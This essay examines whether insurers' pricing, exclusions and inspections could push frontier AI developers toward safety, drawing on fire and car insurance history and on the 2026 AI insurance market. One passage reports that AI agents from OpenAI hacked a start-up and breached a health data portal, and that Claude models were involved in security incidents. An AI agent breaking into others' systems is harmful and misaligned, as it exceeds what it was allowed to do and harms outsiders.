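# Can insurance pricing make frontier AI safer? What other industries do and do not show

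## How does an insurer price a risk, and how could the price make anyone safer?

Regulation by insurance is the use of insurers' prices, conditions and inspections to control dangerous conduct. An insurer promises to pay for somebody else's losses in return for a fixed sum, which gives it a financial stake in how the customer behaves. Fire insurers have drawn up building standards for that reason, and car insurers have paid for crash tests. Several legal scholars and a handful of start-ups now want insurers to put the same pressure on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Deployers, by contrast, are businesses that use an AI model in their own products or operations, such as a bank whose customer-service chatbot runs on a model it licenses.

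Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) sets out the theory at length and applies it to the developers. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk and provide dedicated AI cover, so his employer stands to gain if the idea catches on. In a later essay, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), he says he finished the research before he joined and that the company did not pay for it.

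### Pricing one building

Take a building worth $500,000 that has a 0.4% chance of burning to the ground in any one year, and ignore smaller fires. The expected loss is the chance times the damage:

0.004 × $500,000 = $2,000 a year

An insurer that charged only the expected loss of $2,000 could not stay in business, so the premium, or price of the policy, also includes a margin for costs, uncertainty and profit. With a margin of 50%, the owner pays $3,000. This is more than she would lose on average without insurance, but she buys the policy because a certain $3,000 worries her less than a small chance of losing the building.

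The margin should account for uncertainty because the number of fires varies from year to year. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 buildings, collects $3 million a year and expects four fires, which would cost it $2 million. Its expected loss ratio, meaning claims paid as a share of premiums earned, is 67%. If fires break out independently of one another, seven or more will occur in about one year in nine, and the insurer will then owe at least $3.5 million, more than the $3 million it collected. With 100,000 such buildings, it would expect 400 fires, and the number would typically vary by only about 20 either way, so the loss ratio would hardly change.

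This works only if the fires happen independently. If the buildings stand in one dry town, a single fire may destroy hundreds of them. A bigger pool gives little protection against such correlated losses, which hit many policyholders at once from one cause. Insurers pass on some of that risk through reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy. The firm with 1,000 buildings might pay a reinsurer to cover every fire after the sixth. The insurer also needs a basis for the 0.4% figure. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of American state insurance regulators, defines a catastrophe loss in its *Glossary of Insurance Terms* as a large loss "with little ability to forecast".

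The contract also sets how much of a loss the insurer covers. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. With a limit of $300,000, the owner bears the other $200,000 of a total loss. The deductible is the first part of any loss, which the owner pays. A deductible of $25,000 leaves the owner with an expected loss of $100 a year (0.4% of $25,000) and reduces the insurer's to $1,900.

### What the sprinklers are worth, and to whom

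Suppose sprinklers would halve the chance of a total loss. The expected loss would fall to $1,000, and an insurer that takes the sprinklers into account and keeps its 50% margin would charge $1,500. An insurer that charges the same for every building of that size would still charge $3,000, so the owner would save nothing on the premium by installing sprinklers. The first insurer uses risk-based pricing, which means it bases each customer's premium on that customer's own expected losses.

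An owner with no insurance saves $1,000 a year on average by having sprinklers, so if they cost $800 a year to fit and maintain, and she knows the odds, she installs them. The owner with the flat premium does not, because her insurer pays for fire damage. Economists call this moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. The owner whose insurer prices the sprinklers does install them. So far, though, the price has only restored the incentive that insurance removed. Her saving of $1,500 is larger than the uninsured owner's $1,000 only because the insurer's margin in this example shrinks along with the expected loss. If the insurer's overheads stayed the same, it would cut her premium by $1,000, giving her the same incentive to install sprinklers as she would have without a policy.

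When liability insurance was new, American courts disagreed about whether it would make companies careless. *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention* (Abraham, 2005) recounts that in 1896 the Court of Appeals of Maryland rejected the argument that such a policy would make a transport company careless. The company's premium would depend on its "prudence, care, and skill", so it had the same motive to protect the public as if it bore its own losses. The Supreme Court of Missouri disagreed in 1909, holding that a carrier is directly encouraged to be negligent if it knows a third party will pay for the injuries. The Maryland view prevailed, but it implies at most that insurance preserves a company's existing motive to be careful, and only where the insurer can observe that care and charge accordingly.

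Insurance can make a building safer than it would be without insurance only if something is wrong with the owner's incentives or knowledge. She may not know that sprinklers halve the risk. *Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012), the law review article from which much of the present debate starts, emphasises that insurers supply know-how as well as incentives. Or the fire may spread to neighbours whose losses she does not count. Trout's 2026 essay points out that an insurer covering most of the street does count them, and can afford to reward her for protecting her neighbours. A condensed version of Ben-Shahar and Logue's article, which the Cato Institute published, gives the example of Lojack, a hidden transmitter for recovering stolen cars. It also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, so owners left to themselves buy too few of them. Insurers often take 20% off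 the premium for cars that have one.

Why would the insurer want fewer fires, when sprinklers cut its margin on the building from $1,000 to $500?

An insurer prices by risk mostly because it has competitors. Suppose half the property owners have sprinklers and an insurer charges everybody $2,250, which is the average expected loss of $1,500 plus 50%. A rival offers the owners with sprinklers a policy at $1,500, and they leave. The remaining customers have expected losses of $2,000 each, so the first insurer's loss ratio rises from 67% to 89%. An insurer that cannot tell good risks from bad is left with the bad ones through adverse selection, in which the people most likely to suffer a loss seek the most cover.

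Ben-Shahar and Logue add that once a customer has paid, the insurer keeps the money it would have had to pay out for any fire that doesn't happen, and that cheaper policies attract people who otherwise wouldn't buy one. According to Trout, large companies often buy a policy partly for the safety advice that comes with it. But Trout also reports that some scholars think insurers sometimes let risks grow on purpose, because people buy more insurance when the world is more dangerous. Others dispute this.

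### Insuring against what one owes to others

The fire policy above is first-party insurance, which pays for the customer's own losses. Liability insurance pays what the customer owes to other people. Abraham writes that American insurers first sold it in the 1880s, to employers who feared claims from injured workers. Proposals to regulate AI developers through insurance mainly concern liability insurance, since the harms at issue would fall largely on outsiders.

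Moral hazard is usually worse with liability insurance than with insurance on one's own property. Somebody with a generous fire policy still does not want to be in the house when it burns, but a company with generous liability cover may lose nothing when a stranger is hurt. Trout therefore regards evidence that liability insurers reduce harm as the stronger result. Liability can also fail to deter harm even without insurance. A firm with $50 million in assets that causes $2 billion of damage loses only its $50 million. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, and it has too little reason to guard against an accident that large.

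What a liability insurer expects to pay depends on the law as well as on the danger. Under a rule of negligence, an injurer owes damages only if it failed to take reasonable care, and the victim generally has to prove that. Under strict liability it owes damages whatever care it took. As a rough formula:

expected payout = chance of harm × chance that the customer is liable for it × damages

If the chance of harm is 1% a year and the damages would be $10 million, the expected payout under strict liability is about $100,000, because the chance of being held liable for the harm is close to one. Under a negligence rule, if victims can prove their case four times in ten, the expected payout is $40,000. An insurer can reduce that $40,000 by making accidents rarer. It can also reduce it by making negligence harder to prove, for instance by helping the customer keep damning findings off the record,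 which lowers the insurer's costs but not the harm. Trout calls this the most severe way in which regulation by insurance can fail. Strict liability leaves less room for it. Because even a careful injurer pays, strict liability also puts a price on both the activity level (how much of a dangerous thing somebody does, such as miles driven) and the care level (how carefully they do it).

The argument that making people pay for harm encourages them to prevent it is older than the economic theory. Crystal Eastman published a study of industrial accidents in Pittsburgh when American states were debating whether employers should pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. In a 1910 passage that Abraham quotes, she wanted the cost of each injury to be "not dependent upon the cleverness of lawyers", and expected that employers would then find prevention to be in their own interest. This was a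 minor theme in her book, and she and her allies wrote far more about compensating victims than about preventing injuries.

It also matters who owns the insurer. Ordinary insurance companies belong to outside shareholders. *A Regulator's Introduction to the Insurance Industry* (Klein 2005) lists several other forms, two of which keep coming up in the debate about AI. In a mutual, the policyholders own the insurer, so they share the gain when claims fall and can vote on who runs it. A captive is an insurer that a parent company sets up to cover the parent's own losses, so the premiums stay within the corporate group. Trout notes that Google and Microsoft already use captives, and he objects that a subsidiary is not independent enough to restrain its parent.

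### The insurer's tools

Ben-Shahar and Logue count eleven techniques by which insurers influence conduct, seven used before a loss and four after it. The first is the premium, which they compare to a tax on pollution. A regulator deciding whether to require sprinklers has to weigh their benefit against their cost for every building at once, whereas an insurer only has to estimate how much they reduce the expected loss and lower the premium by that amount. Only owners who can install sprinklers cheaply will then do so. To set such premiums, insurers use long application forms, site surveys, loss data pooled through industry bureaus, and the customer's claims history.

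Deductibles work by leaving part of the loss with the customer. Critics object that this part is simply uninsured, so the insurer deserves no credit for its effect on behaviour. Trout concedes that they have a point but thinks even small deductibles change behaviour out of proportion to their size.

An insurer can also make cover conditional on a precaution, or refuse to insure. Cyber insurers now agree on demanding certain controls, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Refusal can be a severe penalty for a business that cannot operate uninsured. Banks, for example, often lend for large construction projects only if the borrower has the required cover.

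Such conditions do little unless somebody checks that they are met. Insurers of polluting businesses send engineers to see how a landfill is built, and some car insurers record how their customers drive. The NAIC glossary includes inspection of the equipment in its definition of boiler and machinery insurance. Inspectors often give advice as well. The Cato Institute version describes product liability insurers that review a manufacturer's designs, quality controls and warning labels, and workers' compensation insurers that advise employers on workplace layout and staff training.

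After a loss, the insurer investigates and may refuse to pay if the customer broke the terms of the policy. It may also recheck the customer's application. Checking every applicant's statements would be expensive, so insurers tend to trust the answers and examine closely only those of customers who later claim. If a customer lied about something that mattered, the insurer can cancel the policy and refuse to pay the claim. Ben-Shahar and Logue defend this practice as a cheap way to keep applicants honest, though they admit that an insurer could abuse it by asking vague questions and then using the answers to avoid paying. Most policies also require the customer to limit the damage after an accident.

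Safety research and lobbying can reduce risk for more people than a single insurance contract covers. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that tests how well cars protect people in a crash, and they campaigned to make airbags compulsory. This work benefits people who never bought a policy from any of them, so it takes a group of insurers, or one very large one, to pay for it.

*Regulation by Liability Insurance*, a study of cover ranging from car insurance to lawyers' professional liability, describes these tools as responses to adverse selection and moral hazard that can also regulate customers' behaviour. Regulation was not the original purpose of most of them. Ben-Shahar and Logue go further in the abstract of *Outsourcing Regulation*, arguing that in the areas they examine, the law's role shrinks to simple rules of absolute liability or no liability, and people turn to insurers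 for safety instructions.

### The claim in dispute

The disputed claim is that insurance reduces harm compared with liability alone, even after counting the moral hazard that insurance itself causes. Trout calls this a net regulatory effect. It applies only to accidents, since nobody can buy cover for attacks they mean to commit.

The effect of insurance on safety should be measured against a baseline in which firms face lawsuits without insurance. Suppose an industry causes 100 accidents a year under those conditions. The firms then buy policies from an insurer that only pays claims, they grow careless, and accidents rise to 130. When the insurer starts to inspect the firms and adjust their premiums, accidents fall to 110. These measures prevent 20 accidents a year, but the public still suffers ten more than if the firms had no insurance. If accidents had fallen to 85, insurance would have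 had a net regulatory effect of 15 fewer accidents a year.

Much of the encouraging evidence measures how far insurers can reduce harm among people who are already insured. Jin and Vasserman, whom Trout cites, found that American drivers who agreed to let an insurer monitor them became 30% safer. That is a large change and good evidence that monitoring works. But everyone in the comparison had insurance, so the finding doesn't show whether insured, monitored drivers do less harm than they would without insurance. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), also in Trout's references, studied how insurance itself affects traffic deaths and found strong evidence that the spread of car insurance creates moral hazard.

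Trout treats it as settled that insurance sometimes has a net regulatory effect, and asks how often, how strongly and under what conditions. The sceptics he answers think this is uncommon, and that most of what insurers do for safety only mitigates a problem that insurance itself created. Resolving a disagreement about how often and when the effect occurs requires looking at cases, because general arguments about incentives can't settle it.

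The cases all come from industries unlike AI. A fire insurer can price sprinklers because many buildings have stood for years with and without them, and because a building usually changes little in the months after an engineer inspects it. Frontier AI has a few developers, and their models change within months. Trout observes that none of these developers has more than a few years' experience with the technology. A discount for good practice requires some measured link between the practice and the losses. An inspector has to know what to look for, and refusing cover has little effect on a company that can do without it. Which of these tools can insurers use with AI developers?

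## What insurance can AI companies buy today?

Insurers already use two of these tools on AI. They refuse cover by excluding AI from ordinary business policies, and a few test an AI system before insuring it. Both tools mostly affect companies that deploy AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have the usual corporate policies, but as of late 2026 they cannot buy nearly enough cover for a serious accident.

### Silent cover

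Most insured AI risk seems to fall under policies that never mention AI. A commercial general liability policy pays when a business injures someone outside the company, damages their property or defames them. If a retailer's chatbot falsely states that a competitor was convicted of fraud, the retailer's insurer may have to pay because the policy doesn't exclude claims caused by AI. Insurers call this silent cover, meaning cover under an older policy that neither mentions nor excludes the new risk. Other kinds of policy can also provide it. For example, a company's employment practices insurance could cover discrimination by a hiring tool, according to the law firm Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026).

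The broker Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in this category, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report republished by the Hindustan Times. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, had published much the same figure in July for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as moving money. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) lists brokers and insurers among the AIUC study's co-authors, along with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the two figures may not be independent. Aon and AIUC know the market, but both would gain if companies decided that their old policies were inadequate, since AIUC sells new ones and Aon arranges them. *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that some people in the industry told the Financial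 Times that the warnings are overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance. The 90% is best read as a rough guess.

If the guess is roughly right, most AI insurance can't be making anyone more careful, because an insurer that doesn't know a customer uses AI can't offer a discount for using it carefully.

### The exclusions

Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes the standard wording that most American commercial insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional endorsements, which are amendments an insurer attaches to a policy, to take generative AI out of general liability cover. The National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* explains how they differ:

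- CG 40 47 is the broadest. It removes bodily injury and property damage (Coverage A of the standard policy) and also personal and advertising injury (Coverage B, which includes defamation) whenever the harm arises out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes Coverage B only. The retailer would have no cover for the defamed competitor, but would still have it if a customer followed the chatbot's instructions and got hurt.
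- CG 35 08 applies to the separate cover for products and completed operations, meaning injury or damage from goods already sold or work already finished.

Any American insurer that uses ISO's forms may adopt these exclusions, as Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, a survey of 26 AI insurance products and exclusions. Those insurers include AIG and Chubb. An AIG spokesman told the Journal that the company adopts ISO's forms automatically, and AIG had earlier told a state regulator that it had "no plans to implement" AI exclusions, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. Verisk is considering further exclusions for other kinds of AI, including agents.

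Some insurers have written their own, broader exclusions. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion removes coverage for any claim arising from the "use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. Ordinary office software now contains AI, so an insurer could try to apply the exclusion to almost any dispute. That might fail, because courts read ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it and, according to the National Law Review, policyholders are likely to argue that the widest definitions are ambiguous.

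It is hard to say how many businesses have lost cover. Insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026, or about 48 per state, according to a review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. State regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI damages by April, according to reporting by The Information that CSIS repeats in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. But a filing only gives an insurer permission to use an exclusion, and the Bloomberg Law article calls the rollout "limited" so far. By November, the trade press article *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described the exclusions as spreading through both general liability and errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional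 mistakes, and added that most clients hadn't checked.

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objected to AI exclusions in October 2026. Nick Studer, who runs its broking business, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and would cause more disputes. He said Marsh would advise clients to leave insurers that imposed such exclusions, though he conceded that AI agents create some new exposures that need joint work. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, also warned publicly that month of "real confusion and uncertainty" from a broad exclusion, as Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Marsh's position is unsurprising because it negotiates for the companies that buy insurance, and its threat to move clients may matter more than its argument.

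So few AI exclusions are in force that CSIS seems to overstate insurers' role when it describes them as regulating AI "by withdrawal" and calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the United States. Its description also blurs the difference between refusing cover and setting safety conditions for it. A cyber insurer can require multi-factor authentication, but CG 40 47 sets no condition that a customer could meet to get cover. It applies equally to a hospital that tests its chatbot for months and to one that switches it on untested. A blanket exclusion removes moral hazard by leaving the customer uninsured against lawsuits, but it also gives the insurer no reason to inspect how the customer uses AI.

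### Policies that name AI

A small market for affirmative cover, meaning cover that names the risk it insures, has grown up since 2018, and most of it dates from the last two years. The sellers are mainly managing general agents, firms that choose the customers and set the terms while other insurers, often at the Lloyd's marketplace in London, carry the losses. AIUC, Armilla and Testudo all work this way, according to Leung and colleagues. The arrangement weakens the incentive that regulation by insurance relies on, because an agent paid by commission loses less from a bad claim than the insurer behind it does. How much less depends on contracts that are rarely public.

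Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has the longest record. Its aiSure product dates from 2018 and mainly insures against model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change from those in the model's training data. Suppose a company sells banks a fraud detector and guarantees that it will catch 95% of fraudulent payments. If the detector falls short, the seller owes the banks compensation, and Munich Re reimburses the seller. Munich Re insures both firms that build models and firms that use them, Newsmax reported in *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). A spokesman told the Journal in October 2026 that limits go up to $50 million.

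Armilla began selling AI liability cover through Lloyd's in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. The following month it joined the Lloyd's insurer Chaucer in a combined product. Chaucer covers hacking and failures of technology services, while Armilla covers harm from wrong outputs, poor performance, an agent's actions and other model behaviour when no cyber event has occurred. Chaucer and Armilla (2026) advertise AI limits of "$25 million or more" per organisation and pre-agreed rules for splitting a loss between the two policies. Before insuring a company, Armilla tests its model for vulnerabilities and compares its risk management with international standards. Armilla declines to cover some uses regardless of the test results, including medical diagnostics and mental health applications.

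Testudo, a British firm, started underwriting in January 2026. It sells liability cover to mid-sized companies that use AI. Leung and colleagues list 55 threats, ranging from invented facts to stolen training data, and judge from Testudo's public materials that it covers 22 of them. They list no limit for Testudo's cover.

AIUC insures AI agents, with limits of $50 million according to the same survey. Customers must first be certified under AIUC-1, a standard AIUC developed. Certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and mishaps, modelled on real failures, that test areas such as privacy, security and reliability. In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became the first company with a live policy based on the standard. The policy covers voice agents that ElevenLabs' customers use for support, sales and scheduling. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI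 Agent insurance* (2026) uses the example of an agent that gives a caller wrong information. AIUC says that "leading insurers" offer the policy, but its announcement omits their names, the price and the limit, so outsiders cannot tell how much money the insurers have put at risk based on these tests.

Established insurers have mostly added AI wording to policies they already sell. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched a policy for small businesses in March 2026 that covers harms such as water damage caused by a chatbot's bad installation instructions. CFC followed its rival Beazley in September by adding AI to its intellectual property policy, as McGee (2026) reported in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*. Cyber insurers increasingly confirm that they treat a security failure caused by AI like any other. But a sublimit can cap what the insurer pays for one type of loss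 within the whole policy. A $5 million cyber programme might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*.

Brochures can make this market's coverage look broader than it is. Leung and colleagues compared the 55 threats with the 26 products and exclusions, for a total of 1,430 pairs. The public materials indicated whether the threat was covered in 461 of those pairs, and in 53% of the 461 they indicated that it was. The researchers counted a threat as covered if a seller's marketing named it, and they say a count based on actual policy wording would be substantially lower. According to the Bloomberg Law article, some of the new policies insure only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Taken literally,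 the second exclusion would rule out every large language model. None of these sellers' announcements reports a paid claim, so the wording remains largely untested.

### AIUC's case for its own product

*Underwriting Superintelligence*, a July 2025 essay by AIUC's founders, argues that standards, audits and insurance reinforce one another. A standard sets out which precautions a company should take, and an audit checks whether it has taken them. Insurance gives the company a financial reason to pass the audit. The insurer pays when a certified system fails, so it has a reason to keep the standard rigorous. Each failure also shows which precautions didn't work, so the standard can improve faster than a statute would.

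Rune Kvist, a co-founder who used to work at Anthropic, presented this to Fortune (2025) as a middle way between government rules, which he called "hard to get right", and voluntary commitments, which he said AI companies were already retreating from. He compared AIUC-1 to SOC 2, a security certificate that start-ups show to corporate buyers, and predicted a $500 billion market for insuring agents. Deloitte expects AI insurance premiums worldwide to reach at most $4.8 billion by 2032. The two forecasts may not measure quite the same thing, but different definitions are unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap.

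The founders have a commercial interest in the argument. AIUC, which launched that month with $15 million from investors, sells both the certificate and the insurance that depends on it. That doesn't make the argument wrong, since fire insurers had a commercial interest in sprinklers too. But the loop relies on claims to correct the standard, and so far there is little public evidence of any claims. It also relies on whoever runs the audit losing money when the audit is lax, which is less certain for a managing general agent than for an insurer that pays claims with its own money.

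AIUC-1 covers agents that leak data, make things up or act without permission. These failures cause real losses for companies that deploy agents, but they differ from what people fear from frontier developers. A test of a customer-service agent provides little evidence about whether a developer's next model could help somebody build a weapon.

### What has gone wrong so far

Two disputes come up often in insurers' discussions of AI. In the first, Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a bereavement discount, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him a small sum. General liability insurance doesn't cover a refund dispute like this, with or without the CG 40 47 exclusion. Insurers care about the principle that a company can be liable for what its chatbot tells customers, because an airline has thousands of similar conversations.

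In the second, much larger case, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google for at least $110 million. It alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, falsely reported that the state attorney general had sued the company. It also alleges that customers then cancelled contracts, and its complaint puts lost sales in 2024 at $25 million. Google can pay whatever a court decides, but a smaller company that published the same falsehood would normally rely on Coverage B, which both CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 remove.

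In 2026 OpenAI's own agents hacked an AI start-up and breached an Australian health data portal, and Anthropic's own Claude models were involved in several security incidents, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, which draws on Reuters.

When a developer's AI agent breaks into someone else's systems, the victim has the easier insurance claim. Cyber insurance is meant to cover unauthorized access, and the victim's insurer could then try to recover the money from the developer. It is less clear whether the developer's own insurance would pay. Cyber policies generally assume that the policyholder is the one who gets hacked. Errors-and-omissions policies are written around services to customers, and the victim may never have been one. A policy that covers a scheduled model used for a declared purpose probably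 wouldn't help either, because the break-in would fall outside that purpose. If the developer had told the agent to attack something as part of a test, the insurer might also argue that the harm was not an accident.

The law is unclear too, like the policies. Anthropic's share prospectus says that courts have not settled whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else, and that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate". A stranger whose system an agent enters has no contract with Anthropic that could cap liability. Under section 1's rough formula, the insurer has to estimate the chance that the customer is liable, but there is hardly any case law on these events to base an estimate on.

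### Cover compared with exposure

The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025. Anthropic was then using its own money to help fund a $1.5 billion settlement, five times OpenAI's cover. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money in place of insurance. If a company can do that, insurers cannot discipline it by threatening to withdraw cover.

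AI companies appear to want more insurance than insurers offer. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurance seller Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest AI companies are willing and able to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has a commercial interest in the claim, but Anthropic made a similar one in a document for which it can be sued. Its prospectus, filed in October 2026, told investors that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* adds that the company may be unable to insure some AI liabilities at a reasonable price "or at all". The passage doesn't show that Anthropic expects such a loss, because prospectuses list every risk a lawyer can think of, as a finance professor points out in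 CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Insurers worry more about many claims at once than about one large claim. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, but not 10,000 claims caused by one mistake at an AI provider whose model thousands of businesses use. Such losses are correlated, like the fires in the dry town, and some cyber insurers already exclude them. AIUC's July study, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion of direct damage. A $50 million policy would pay 0.05% of that. The study nevertheless argues that insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates. It leaves the worst cases to special arrangements, such as a mutual owned by the developers or a government backstop.

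A small policy could still do some good. Insurers often rely on simulated tests to underwrite AI, which amounts to an outside audit, and developers buy specialist policies partly to reassure regulators and investors. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that directors-and-officers insurance, which protects executives from personal liability, could add pressure too. He thinks an insurer could in some cases deny that cover because of a safety problem the company had recorded internally under its voluntary agreement with the government. Executives care about that cover, but the threat of losing it might lead them to record less, which is close to the failure Trout considers most severe.

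The premium gives a frontier developer little reason to change. Even if an insurer charged $5 million a year for $50 million of coverage and halved the price for better safety work, the developer would save only $2.5 million a year, and investors expect to value the company at more than $1 trillion. The insurer gains from making accidents rarer, but the coverage limit gives it no financial reason to keep a $100 billion accident down to $100 million, because it would pay $50 million either way.

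## What did insurers do for the safety of buildings and cars?

Advocates of AI insurance often start with fire and car insurance. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, argues that insurers helped make electrical goods, American cars and Philadelphia's houses safer, and could do the same for AI. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC, and Trout was working for it as a consultant when they wrote the paper. Much of their history is accurate. Insurers inspected buildings, paid for a testing laboratory and campaigned for airbags. It is much harder to show how many fires and deaths this prevented. In both industries, insurers also relied on governments to make some of the precautions they favoured compulsory.

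### Philadelphia's wooden houses

The Philadelphia Contributionship, which Benjamin Franklin helped to found in 1752, was the first American fire insurance mutual to last, and it still sells insurance. The three writers call it the country's first, but residents of Charleston, South Carolina, formed the Friendly Society in 1735, according to Baranoff, a historian of American fire insurance. A major fire put that company out of business about five years later.

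The Philadelphia Contributionship priced by risk from the start. It sent master carpenters to survey each house, and the directors then decided whether to insure it and at what rate. According to *Surveying the Present*, an essay in the company's archive, the best rates went to brick houses with nine-inch walls between neighbouring houses and a door onto a roof with iron rails. The company charged the most for wooden houses with wooden partitions, and it charged extra for buildings that housed a risky trade, such as a chemist's shop or a malthouse.

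Some of these preferences became conditions of insurance. In 1768 the directors told their clerk not to order a survey of any house outside the city until it had the rails and the trap door. In 1769 the company stopped insuring wooden buildings. It also paid for some precautions itself. During the Revolutionary War it hired a man to sweep the chimneys of houses where the army had quartered soldiers.

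Refusing cover worked best when owners had no other insurer to turn to. The Contributionship was Philadelphia's only fire insurer until 1784, according to the Library Company of Philadelphia. After a burning shade tree set fire to a member's house, it refused to insure houses with trees in front. Members who wanted to keep their trees left and founded a rival, which became known as the Green Tree. In 1810 the Contributionship replaced its ban with an additional deposit for tree owners, and in 1823 it dropped the deposit too. Competition may have corrected a mistake here, if the trees weren't dangerous enough to justify a ban, but it can just as easily undermine a condition worth keeping.

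An insurer could refuse to cover a wooden building, but it couldn't stop someone from putting up an uninsured one beside a brick house it covered. The Philadelphia Contributionship's *Timeline* records that in 1795 the company joined other insurers in asking the city to ban wooden buildings in crowded districts. The city passed its *Ordinance to prevent the erection of wooden buildings within certain limits* in June 1796. Trout and his co-authors write that Franklin solved the city's fire crisis "not through regulation but through market incentives", which leaves out the petition and the ordinance.

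It is also unclear whether anyone had solved the crisis. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Philadelphia Contributionship* credits the company's refusal to insure wooden buildings with encouraging brick construction, but it also says that a more reliable water supply and better equipment improved the city's firefighting. Neither this account nor the company's own compares how often insured and uninsured houses burned. In 1850, almost a century after the Contributionship opened, one fire destroyed 354 buildings in the city.

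### City fires and price-fixing

A fire that spread across a whole district could ruin insurers as well as property owners. A fire in New York in 1835 bankrupted 23 of the city's 26 local fire insurance companies. Baranoff writes that insurers learned from this to spread their business across many cities. They came to limit their coverage in any one place, rarely taking on more than $10,000 within a single block.

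But they charged too little. Competition kept premiums close to what fires cost in ordinary years, which left almost nothing to cover a great fire that might come once or twice in a generation. The Chicago fire of 1871 bankrupted 68 of the roughly 200 insurers operating there, and policyholders recovered only about 40% of what those companies and the survivors owed them. Section 1 gave competition as the main reason insurers price by risk, but in nineteenth-century fire insurance it also pushed the price of catastrophe coverage well below its expected cost.

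The industry responded by fixing prices. By the mid-1880s, boards of local insurance agents were setting minimum rates in cities throughout the United States. These cartels inspected buildings and pooled loss data that no single company could afford to collect. Some introduced schedule rating, which added a charge for each defect, such as a lack of fire doors, and gave credit for each improvement. The sprinkler discount in section 1 was one of these credits, and it came from insurers that had largely stopped competing on price. Higher rates also left insurers better able to pay claims. They paid about 90% of what they owed after the Baltimore fire of 1904 and the San Francisco earthquake and fire of 1906.

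Policyholders resented the prices, and 19 states had outlawed such agreements by 1906, to little effect. New York supervised the rates instead. Its 1911 law required insurers to submit uniform statistics on premiums and losses, and in 1914 the industry set up a national bureau to collect them. American fire insurers therefore got standard industry-wide data more than 160 years after the Contributionship's first survey, and partly because a state demanded it. The Insurance Services Office, which wrote the AI exclusions described in section 2, later grew out of the same system of rating bureaus.

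### The factory mutuals

New England's mill owners found a way to reward precautions without a cartel. In 1835 Zachariah Allen, who owned a textile mill in Rhode Island, asked for a lower premium because he had made his mill harder to burn. His insurer refused because it charged all textile mills the same rate. Allen and other mill owners then set up a mutual company to insure each other. It accepted only well-protected mills, inspected them and returned premiums it didn't need for claims. Similar companies followed, and these factory mutuals became early promoters of automatic sprinklers.

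An owner in a factory mutual had two reasons to accept inspections. He might lose his cover if his mill failed one, and he shared the cost when another member's mill burned. The inspectors saw many mills of similar design, so they could apply what they learned from one fire to the other mills.

Trout writes in his 2026 essay that mutuals have historically had the best record of combining effective oversight with lasting financial protection. The factory mutuals fit that description, but part of their success must come from selecting safer mills. A mutual that turns away the mills most likely to burn will have few claims even if its inspectors change nothing. To measure the inspectors' effect, we would need to know how often the same mills burned before they joined, or how often equally well-built mills burned outside the mutuals.

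### From a furnace test to a building code

Electricity created a danger that a carpenter couldn't judge by looking at the walls. In 1893 insurers brought William Merrill, a young electrician from Boston, to Chicago to examine the wiring hazards of the World's Columbian Exposition. The next year he opened a small testing laboratory with insurers' money, and it grew into Underwriters Laboratories (UL). UL went on to test many other products, including fire doors, which show how a laboratory test can end up as law:

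1. Engineers mount a door in a wall, heat one side of it in a furnace and time how long it holds back the fire. The test method and the pass mark together make up the standard.
2. The laboratory lists the designs that pass and lets the manufacturer label them. It keeps visiting the factory, because a manufacturer could otherwise submit one good door and sell thousands of worse ones.
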